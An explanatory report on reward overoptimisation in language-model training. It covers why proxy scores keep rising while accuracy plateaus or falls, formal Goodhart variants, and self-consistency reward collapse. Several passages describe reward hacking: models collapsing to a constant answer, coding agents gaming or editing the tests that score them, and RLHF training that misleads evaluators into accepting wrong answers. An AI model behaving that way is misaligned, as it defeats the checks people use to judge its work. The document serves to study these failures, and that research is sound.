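# When training keeps raising a proxy for success but accuracy stops improving

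## What it means for a success score and accuracy to come apart

Developers train many AI models by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to raise the scores. The score is a proxy for something developers care about but cannot easily train on directly, most often whether the answers are correct. The score and accuracy usually rise together for at least a while, but in some training runs the score keeps rising after accuracy has stopped improving or begun to fall.

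Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on 17,398 maths problems without using the correct answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and every attempt that matched the most common answer earned a reward. Accuracy on separate test problems rose for 400 to 600 rounds, then collapsed while the reward jumped to about its maximum. After 1,200 rounds, the model was responding to every problem with some stray text and the answer 1.

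### The loop, the proxy and the target

A training loop repeats three steps. The model generates several answers to each problem in a batch. A verifier, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores them. An update then changes the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning is training of this kind.

In outline, the training loop takes each answer's reward and subtracts the average reward for that problem. Suppose 24 of 32 answers to a problem are "12" and the other 8 are something else. A self-consistency reward gives 1 to answers that match the model's own most common answer and 0 to the rest, so the average is 0.75. Each "12" gets +0.25 and each other answer gets −0.75, which makes "12" more likely next time, whether or not it is correct. Once all 32 answers agree, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing more from that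 problem.

Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model on chosen outputs, making it more likely to reproduce them. A score can also be used to choose those outputs. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each problem eight times, then fine-tuned it on the shortest answer to each problem that passed a correctness check.

The proxy is the score that the training loop optimises or selects by. The target metric is the measure that the proxy should track, such as accuracy against known answers, and it is not used to update the model. Developers compute it periodically on saved copies of the model (checkpoints) and plot it next to the proxy. The same quantity can play either role, so correctness is the proxy when the loop rewards correct answers and the target when the loop rewards agreement. A team that picks its final checkpoint by test accuracy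 is selecting on its target, and needs a second test set for an unbiased measure of accuracy.

Decoupling means the proxy keeps improving while the target metric levels off or falls. The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Three shapes

The invented figures below describe three training runs that happen to share one proxy curve.

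| Checkpoint | Proxy, all three runs | Accuracy, levels off | Accuracy, rises then falls | Accuracy, never moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 38% | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 44% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 46% | 43% | 29% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 46% | 37% | 31% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 46% | 30% | 30% |

A developer could not tell from the proxy column alone which run they had. Measuring accuracy too rarely is nearly as bad. A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would record 30% both times, whether accuracy rose 16 points and fell back or never changed.

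All three shapes occur in practice. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a case of levelling off from the AI company Anthropic. Researchers split a set of human preference judgements in half and trained a reward model on each half to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then optimised a language model against the first reward model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer produced gains on the second.

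In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised against an imitation, the gold score first rose and then fell. They call optimising a proxy past that peak overoptimisation. The target can also stay nearly flat. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on a reward for human approval raised approval by 9.4 and 6.0 points in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 points in programming, but barely increased correctness.

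If accuracy plateaus, the last checkpoint is about as good as any, and more training mostly wastes computing time. If accuracy declines, the developers already have a better checkpoint and can go back to it. Accuracy levels off once the proxy's gains stop coming from correct answers, but it falls only if the updates make correct answers less likely.

Accuracy can level off in a healthy run too. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthy run as one in which the reward on training problems and the reward on held-out problems approach their plateaus together. *From the Inside Out* (2026) contains a borderline case. A model trained on its own majority votes quickly reached the upper limit of agreement, and its accuracy levelled off at around step 125. By then the proxy, agreement, could rise no further, but this still seems to count as decoupling because agreement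 had reached its limit without a matching rise in accuracy.

### Why this is not overfitting

The literature sometimes conflates overoptimisation with overfitting, which also produces one curve that rises and another that doesn't. A model that overfits memorises its training examples, so its accuracy improves on them but gets worse on fresh examples. Both curves show the same measure on different data. In overoptimisation, Lambert explains, the model really does get better at the proxy, and the problem is the choice of metric. Lambert adds in *Lecture 9* of a course on the same subject that the proxy score improves on validation data too.

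Measuring the proxy on new problems and accuracy on the training problems helps distinguish this failure from overfitting. A model trained to match its own majority vote, and which has collapsed to answering 1 every time, would pass a check for overfitting because its answers to new problems would still agree almost perfectly. But its accuracy would be low even on the training problems, whereas a model that had memorised those problems would answer them correctly.

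Ghosh and colleagues use "reward hacking" differently from this report, where it means earning a high proxy score by behaviour that does not do the intended task. They trained models on school maths with a reward for correct final answers. For two of their three models, in the runs with four answers per problem, the reward on held-out problems lagged behind the reward on training problems. They call this reward hacking, but it is overfitting in this report's terms because the same correctness check produces both rewards.

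The two problems can also occur together. A reward model can overfit the human judgements it learned from, and a language model trained against it will then learn its errors. The language model's scores have decoupled from what people want, but the overfitting is in the reward model. Anthropic's split-data experiment can detect the part of the gap caused by this overfitting. It would miss any bias present in both halves of the data, because both reward models would share it.

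### One attempt, many attempts, and distance from the start

"Accuracy" usually means pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. A small p can therefore give a high pass@k. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) gives the example of a problem with a 1% success rate per attempt, which a model will solve at least once in 256 attempts with probability 0.92. At a success rate of 0.01%, that probability is only 0.025.

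Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 35%, and its average pass@16 is about 91%. If training moves the success rates to 95% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 47.5% and pass@16 falls to 50%. The model has become more reliable on the problem it usually solved, but it can no longer solve the one it solved occasionally. Researchers call the underlying process sharpening, the concentration of probability on answers the model already favoured. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports this pattern in real checkpoints, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop is small, equal to one problem in a set of thirty.

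KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model's output distribution from the starting model's. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of the trained probability divided by the starting probability. If the starting model gave an answer 60% of the time and the trained model always gives it, the divergence on that answer is ln(1/0.6), about 0.5. If the starting model gave the answer once in a thousand attempts, it is ln(1000), about 6.9. KL divergence therefore rises much more when a model adopts an answer it rarely gave than when it settles on one it already favoured. Shafayat and colleagues saw a sharp increase in KL divergence at the point where accuracy began to fall.

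KL divergence is a limited measure that shows only how far a model has moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues note that a model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the target, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same gain than picking the best-scoring of several samples does.

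### Four explanations for the same chart

*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that a benchmark gain can mean that training raised the limit of what the model can do, helped it reach that limit faster, or changed what the benchmark measures. The lack of a gain is just as ambiguous. Four explanations are plausible for most charts where the success score keeps rising but accuracy doesn't, and more than one can be true of the same run.

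The model may be exploiting the proxy, which is called reward hacking. The crudest form is the degenerate shortcut, a trivial strategy that scores well without using the content of the task, such as giving the same answer to every question. Reading the outputs is often enough to detect this, but subtler cases need a second test. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests and kept another hidden. Strong and weak models both scored near the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker ones scored much lower on the hidden tests. Exploitation also depends on the model and the task, not only the proxy. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that majority-vote rewards made a general-purpose model worse at maths even as its reward rose, while a maths-specialised model stayed stable.

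A less alarming possibility is that the model has reached a ceiling. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that turn up among the samples, so a problem the model never solves gives it no correct answer to reinforce. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the pass rate R on held-out problems to a curve that flattens as computing effort C grows:

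R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the effort at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Accuracy curves normally level off as they approach A, but A depends on the whole training recipe, not only the model. When Khatri and colleagues raised the numerical precision of one calculation in the model's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes an apparent plateau caused by a schedule that shrank each update as training went on. Accuracy started rising again when the update size was held constant.

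A broader version of the ceiling explanation is that the starting model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) drew this conclusion after finding that trained models beat their starting models when given few attempts per problem (small k) but lose to them when given many (large k). Later evidence is more mixed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training while others stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones. Yang tested nine public models under the usual limits on answer length, looking for a statistically sound crossing, where the trained model falls behind its starting model as k grows.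 One narrowly qualified, but none did after correction for multiple comparisons. With a much longer limit and new problems, two smaller models did show genuine crossings, while two larger ones showed no statistically supported loss.

A real ceiling can explain why accuracy stops rising, but not why it falls or why the proxy keeps rising. With a self-consistency reward, sharpening can explain the rising proxy. Such a reward favours the answers the model already gives most often, and *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes how training collapses the model onto its initial majority answers. If those answers are right on 46% of problems, agreement will climb towards 100% while accuracy climbs to 46% and stays there, as in the first run of the table. This can happen without the model gaming the reward or getting worse.

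In other cases, the proxy and the target measure different things that are both worth having. Lambert quotes a 2023 technical report on the Qwen models, whose developers found that training on preference data improved human preference evaluations but degraded benchmark scores. Lambert argues that style has real value to readers, so a model's preference scores can rise for a legitimate reason while its maths gets no better. The developers then face a trade-off between two goals. The rise counts as exploitation if the people giving the scores would change them once they knew everything about the output. The evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* presumably would, since they more often marked wrong outputs as correct after the model was trained.

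Finally, a measurement may be faulty. Length limits are a common cause, because most evaluations count an unfinished answer as wrong. Yang found that under a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), one starting model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts, against 12.2% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the trained model's apparent lead came from finishing more of its answers. If training makes answers longer, the same limit can lower measured accuracy even when the model reasons just as well. Marking rules matter about as much. In the constant-update run from *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8% under strict marking, but from 30.0% to 40.8% under lenient marking. Over that run, the share of answers with the required formatting tags rose from about 11% to 98%.

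Chance variation can also change a model's score when the model itself hasn't changed. The standard guard against this is a frozen control, an untrained copy of the model that goes through the same evaluation as the trained one. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) evaluated a frozen model twice on 200 maths problems, with one answer per problem. It appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of them and to learn six others. When they judged each problem by 128 sampled answers instead, one apparent loss and no apparent gains remained.

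## Theory of why an optimised proxy stops tracking its target

Some proxies, such as a reward model trained beforehand, give an output the same score throughout a training run, and they fail because some of those scores are wrong. A self-consistency reward changes during training because it depends on the model's current answers, and it can fail by reinforcing the model's own mistakes.

### Four ways a fixed proxy can fail

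*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. These mechanisms often occur together. The training examples below are hypothetical.

Regressional Goodhart affects every inexact proxy, because the proxy's score mixes true value with noise. Choosing the highest-scoring outputs therefore also selects for errors that raise the score. A developer who fine-tunes on the top 1% of answers by reward-model score will include some mediocre answers that the reward model happened to overrate.

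Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Suppose a reward model learned from answers of 50 to 300 words, and the longer ones were usually more complete. Training against it might produce 3,000-word answers whose extra length is repetition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

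In causal Goodhart, training raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, correct solutions often have tidy working because careful reasoning produces both. If a developer rewards tidy working, the model can earn the reward by formatting its answers neatly without reasoning any better. In the most direct version, the model tampers with the measurement itself, as when a coding agent edits the tests that score it.

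Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. If a developer pays contractors for every worked solution that an automatic checker accepts, some contractors will learn the checker's weaknesses and submit wrong solutions that pass, and the model then trains on them. Reward hacking can happen without such an agent, because a training update makes high-scoring outputs more likely whatever the reason for their scores. Extremal and causal failures can therefore arise in a model that isn't trying to beat the scorer.

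### Noise that wastes effort but does no harm

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Let V be an output's true value, X the scorer's error and U = V + X the proxy score. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Given only the score u, V and X have the same expected value by symmetry. They add up to u, so each is u/2 on average. An output that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2.

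The table applies this to a developer who draws several outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Outputs drawn | Average score of the one kept | Its average value | Average value if chosen by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Drawing more outputs always raises value on average, but only half as fast as it raises the score. The gap between them widens from 1.09 to 2.29. This isn't decoupling, because value is still rising.

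Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, generalise the calculation to errors that depend on value. If value has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then at high scores each extra point of proxy brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of value. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is one half. A more precise scorer with b = 0.25 would give 0.8. The ratio is negative only if c is below −a, meaning that the scorer strongly underrates good outputs and overrates bad ones. That also requires the errors to vary more than value does. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy costs a quarter of a point of value.

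But such a proxy would mislead training from the first update. When value and error are jointly normal, expected value is a linear function of the score, so it can't rise and then fall as the score increases, and a peak must have some other cause.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that, among outputs scoring above a threshold, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. In the normal case value still keeps growing, so they call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. A weak correlation among a model's best-scoring outputs is therefore poor evidence that optimisation has stopped working.

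Gao and colleagues used the regressional model to interpret their results. They reasoned that if this kind of noise were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy. It eventually fell in their experiments, so there had to be another cause. The argument assumes that the noise has no extreme outliers.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose a scorer measures value exactly, except that one output in a thousand triggers a bug that adds 100 points, regardless of the output's value. Value is again normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold.

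| Threshold | Share of kept outputs with the bug | Average value of kept outputs | Average value if there were no bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.52 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 4% | 2.27 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.89 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.13 | 4.23 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 5.19 |

Mild selection works almost as well as it would with a perfect scorer. Once the threshold passes about 2.5, buggy outputs increasingly replace good ones. By 5, the kept outputs are no better than random ones, because nearly all of them were selected for a reason unrelated to quality.

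Heavy-tailed errors have the same effect without any single bug. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are rare but not negligible, and their size has no upper limit. If value has a light tail, an output with an extreme score is far more likely to be an ordinary output with a huge error than an extraordinarily good one.

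El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of the problem depends on the tail of the distribution of the error between the proxy and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, which is close to the distinction between a plateau and a decline in accuracy.

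Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the proxy's error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in value disappears as the proxy grows without limit. The average value of outputs above a proxy threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. It doesn't fall below that average, because when error is independent of value, a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold. These assumptions therefore cannot lead to unlimited harm, a point also made in the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post about the same mathematics.

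Developers often try to prevent overoptimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the model's KL divergence from its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. They take all outputs whose error exceeds a large number t and raise their combined probability to c/t, for a constant c. These outputs add at least about c to the average score, however large t is. As t grows, the change affects fewer outputs, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

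Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the model produces the overrated outputs 1% of the time, which raises its average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in 100,000 outputs. The average score still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. The rest of the model's outputs hardly change, so their value hardly changes either. If the errors followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.

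This proves that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training process. They also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes value grow without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper limit.

Two public reward models were tested for heavy tails in their scores. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences were approximately normal, and so were the larger model's scores on 16,000 short texts from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random sequences were harder to classify. A search for text that the larger model would overrate found nothing dangerous. The best example was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence, and doing so would raise the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03 points. The search covered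 a tiny part of the possible texts, but it doesn't support the idea that heavy tails are the usual cause of overoptimisation.

A bounded reward also rules out this failure. Rewards for correct answers, passed tests or agreement with a majority usually lie between 0 and 1, so no single output can earn an enormous score. When training on a bounded reward goes wrong, there must be another cause.

### Errors that depend on value

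If the reward models are light-tailed, the theorem for independent errors predicts that value will keep rising, yet Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors in real reward models are not independent of value, since a reward model may overrate features that people dislike. They also allow that Gao's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones.

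A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that even a slight dependence of the scorer's error on value can stop value from growing with the proxy. Value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer is exact for outputs whose value is below −1 or above 1, and for those in between it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The scorer is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But mediocre outputs with large positive errors are much more common than excellent outputs, so most high-scoring outputs are mediocre. Raising the score threshold from 1 to 3 cuts the average value of the outputs above it from about 0.74 to 0.34. Kwa and colleagues give the limit at extreme thresholds as 0. Working through the integral gives 1, because the outputs with the very highest scores are mostly near the top of the noisy range. With either limit, the proxy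 grows without bound while average value does not.

How errors relate to value can matter as much as how large the errors get. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case in which large errors tend to accompany low value. As the threshold m rises, the average value of the selected outputs falls towards its minimum, and the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter-tailed error. In this example a lighter tail makes value fall faster, the opposite of what the results for independent errors would suggest.

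### Running into a limit

The target can decline even without noise. When a proxy rewards two good things and training can no longer improve both, training can still reduce the one that matters to increase the other.

Suppose a proxy is the sum of an answer's correctness, x, and its polish, y, but the developer wants only correctness. The model has limited capacity, so 2x + y can't exceed 3, and a unit of correctness uses twice as much capacity as a unit of polish. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 0 and raises both equally, since the proxy weights them equally. It reaches the limit at x = 1 and y = 1. After that, training can raise the proxy only by giving up correctness for twice as much polish, so it ends at x = 0 and y = 3. The proxy has gone from 0 to 2 to 3, and correctness from 0 to 1 and back to 0.

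*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning in general. It represents a policy, the rule by which a system chooses actions, as a point whose coordinates are how often the system takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

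Training on the proxy moves the policy in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, in the direction that most increases the proxy. Moving that way may lower the true reward, even though the proxy's original direction raised it. Each new face changes the direction again, and the proxy gains less for the same amount of movement. Karwowski and colleagues infer that the true reward is more likely to fall as optimisation continues, and less likely to fall when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

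One study measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. It used small simulated worlds, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated environments, and made each proxy by blending the true reward with a random one in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which covered 30,400 data points. That percentage depends on the worlds and blends chosen, so it isn't an estimate for language models. It does show that such declines aren't rare, though an imperfect proxy doesn't always cause one.

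The geometry also gives a stopping rule. The developer sets θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops before the first step where the proxy's gain per unit of distance the policy moves is below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, the proxy vector (1, 1) has length 1.41 and lies 45 degrees from correctness, so setting θ to 45 degrees gives a cut-off of 1. The first stretch gains 2 over a distance of 1.41, a rate of 1.41. The second gains 1 over a distance of 2.24, a rate of 0.45, so training stops before it, at x = 1 and y = 1, where correctness peaks.

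The rule can also stop training too early. Polish also lies 45 degrees from the proxy, so if polish had been the real goal, the rule would have stopped training at 1 when 3 was available. In the simulated worlds, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. But if the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the decline is as large as it would have been without the rule.

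### A loop that rewards its own majority answer

A self-consistency reward is bounded and has no separate scorer with errors to exploit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) derives how repeated training on this reward changes a model's answers.

Let π(y) be the probability that the current model gives response y, q(y) the probability after an update and r(y) the reward. An ideal update chooses q to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from π:

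Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/π(y))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing. That means r(y) − β ln(q(y)/π(y)) must be the same for every response, and rearranging gives

q(y) = π(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only responses that end in the majority answer earn the reward of 1, so an update multiplies their probabilities by e^(1/β) and leaves the rest alone, before dividing everything by the new total. If p is the probability of the majority answer before the update, its probability afterwards is

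p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), whether or not that answer is correct. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a bigger step.

He et al. then prove a convergence theorem that assumes the majority answer stays the same throughout training and every update raises its probability, p. The proof uses a slightly stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least some minimum fraction of the ideal step. Then p tends to 1 and the probability of every other answer tends to 0. Responses that reach the majority answer keep their original probabilities relative to one another. Eventually, 1 − p shrinks by a constant factor per update, which is e^(−1/β) if the updates are ideal.

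The formula measures each step from the current model. If the KL penalty stayed tied to the original model and the majority didn't change, training would settle at the result of a single ideal update. With β = 1, an answer that started at a probability of 0.5 would settle at 0.73. A small β removes most of this limit. With β = 0.1, the same answer would settle above 0.9999.

### A worked example

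Suppose a model partly understands a set of problems. On 60% of them, its most common answer is right and has probability 0.5. On the other 40%, its most common answer is wrong and has probability 0.4, while the right answer has probability 0.3. With β = 1, each ideal update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, about 2.72. When that answer is right, one update raises its odds from 1 to 2.72 and its probability from 0.5 to 0.73. When it is wrong, one update raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.64. The right answer's probability then falls from 0.3 to 0.18, because all answers except the most common one shrink by the same proportion.

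| Ideal updates | Probability of the commonest answer, where it is right | Probability of the commonest answer, where it is wrong | Probability of the right answer, where the commonest is wrong | Mean reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
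| Limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The mean reward is the average probability of the most common answer, and it tends to 1. Accuracy tends to 0.60, the share of problems whose most common answer at the start was correct. Here the gains from sharpening on those problems outweigh the losses on the others, so accuracy rises and then levels off.

A developer could have scored 0.60 without any training by majority voting, which means drawing many answers to each problem from the model and submitting the most common one. In this example, training teaches the model only to give in one attempt the answer that voting would have produced.

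Whether accuracy ends higher or lower depends on the share of problems whose most common answer is right at the start. If that share were only 20% and the probabilities were otherwise the same, accuracy would start at 0.34 and fall to 0.20. With a share of 37.5%, accuracy would end where it started. Just below that, accuracy can rise slightly before it falls. With a share of 35%, it goes from 0.370 to 0.371 after one update and then falls to 0.35. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the most common answers don't change, but it can't end up below the share of problems on which those answers were right. In the original mix, that share is 0.60, well above the starting accuracy of 0.42.

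### How accuracy can collapse

Some real runs end far below that floor. For example, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained collapsed to the answer 1. Accuracy on the mix above can fall below 0.42 only if the majority answers change, and the theorem assumes that they don't.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. It would earn the same reward as a model that has settled on its original majority answers, even though in the worked example the constant answer is almost never right and the majority answers are right 60% of the time. Further training would not move a model off the constant answer, because unanimous samples give it nothing to learn from.

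He and colleagues tested their assumption of a stable majority on four problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per update. Over 50 updates, the probability of the most common answer rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5%, and the majority answer never changed. These conditions were more favourable than those of their ordinary training runs, which use only eight samples per problem. On the harder problems in the worked example, the right answer would get more votes than the most common wrong one in about 29% of rounds with eight samples, but in fewer than one in 10,000 with 1,024. With small samples, training can therefore reward different answers from one round to the next.

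The derivation also considers training on one problem at a time and treats each problem's probabilities as separate, but a language model uses the same parameters for all problems. An update that makes "1" more likely on one problem may therefore make it more likely on others. If that continued, "1" could overtake the original majority answer on one problem after another. This is a plausible way for the model to end up giving the same answer to every problem, but the theorem neither describes it nor gives the conditions under which it would happen.

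The theorem also doesn't cover problems outside the training set. In a deliberately extreme check, He and colleagues collected votes once on 1,024 problems and trained on those votes for 1,024 updates. The reward reached its maximum while accuracy on three maths tests fell to zero. The majority labels were fixed throughout, so even a stable majority in training doesn't protect accuracy on other problems.

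A different model of self-training does predict a decline. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) studies linear regression with more parameters than training examples. The first round fits a model to noisy labels. Each later round draws new inputs, labels them with the previous model's predictions and fits a new model to those labels. There is no reward, but after the first round the model still learns only from its own outputs.

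Each new set of inputs covers only some of the possible directions in the data, so every refit discards part of the previous fit. At first this removes mostly noise, and error falls. Once little noise remains, further rounds mainly erase the signal. Wu and colleagues derive a formula for each effect, and the sum can produce a U-shaped error curve. In one case, there are twice as many parameters as examples, the signal is as strong as the noise, and the inputs vary 25 times as much in the signal's direction as in any other. The formulas then give an error of 1.00 after the first fit, 0.08 after six more rounds, 0.13 after ten and 0.32 after twenty. The error eventually returns to 1.00, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The U shape disappears if the inputs vary equally in every direction.

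Language models are much more complicated than linear regressions, and the information loss here depends on refitting to limited samples. The result still matters because it shows that repeatedly learning from one's own outputs can be enough to cause a decline, without a faulty scorer or a degenerate shortcut.

### Predicting the turning point

In a training loop based on majority votes, a developer can use theory to predict where accuracy will plateau before training starts. This requires correct answers for a sample of the training problems and many attempts at each from the original model. If the theorem's assumptions hold, accuracy on those problems should level off at the share of them for which the model's most common answer is correct. Accuracy well below that share would mean that the majority answers had changed or the measurement was wrong.

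Timing is much harder to predict. With β = 1 and ideal updates, the remaining shortfall in p eventually shrinks by 63% per update. If each update covers only 1% of the ideal step, halving the shortfall takes about 110 updates. The theorem doesn't give this fraction, which depends on details such as the learning rate and batch size. It also can't be used to predict when a collapse would happen, because it assumes that the majority answers don't change, and a collapse would be caused by such a change.

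With a fixed reward model, the turning point depends on errors in outputs that the model may not yet produce, so sampling the starting model reveals little about them. The stopping rule from Karwowski and colleagues requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and estimating that angle requires measuring the true reward. Wu and colleagues give a method for estimating the best stopping round from data, but they prove that it works only for their regression setting.

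*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) identifies a related gap in earlier research, which often takes the reward model as given and does not examine how far the preference data behind it allow a language model to move safely from its starting point. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the rise and fall of the true score in their own experiments, but doing so requires measuring that score. For now, a developer who wants to know when accuracy will peak has to keep measuring it during the run.

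## Experiments in which the true score is known

Collecting human judgements at every checkpoint is expensive, so researchers who study overoptimisation often train a model against a weaker proxy and evaluate it with a stand-in for the true score that they can compute as often as they like. They call this stand-in the gold score. It may come from a large reward model, a panel of language models or an exact calculation.

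### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues introduced this design for language models in 2022, with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They generated pairs of answers to the same prompts and labelled the answer with the higher gold score as better, which gave them 100,000 comparisons without new human labelling. They used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

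The experiments used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected. The model doesn't change, and the KL divergence depends only on n. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues scaled the scores so that the starting model averaged 0 and the gold score had a variance of 1. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R closely followed

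R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

with separate values of α and β for each method. A larger α means that early optimisation pays off faster, and a larger β means that the gains wear away sooner. Both formulas came from trying different curves, not from theory, and the second probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The first passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also fitted new results up to n = 60,000.

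### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the gold score αd − βd² peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the gold score αd − βd ln d has slope α − β ln d − β. The slope is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score reaches its peak of βd.

The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.36 and β = 0.12 for reinforcement learning.

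| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2 | 7.39 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 54.6 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.80 | 0.89 |
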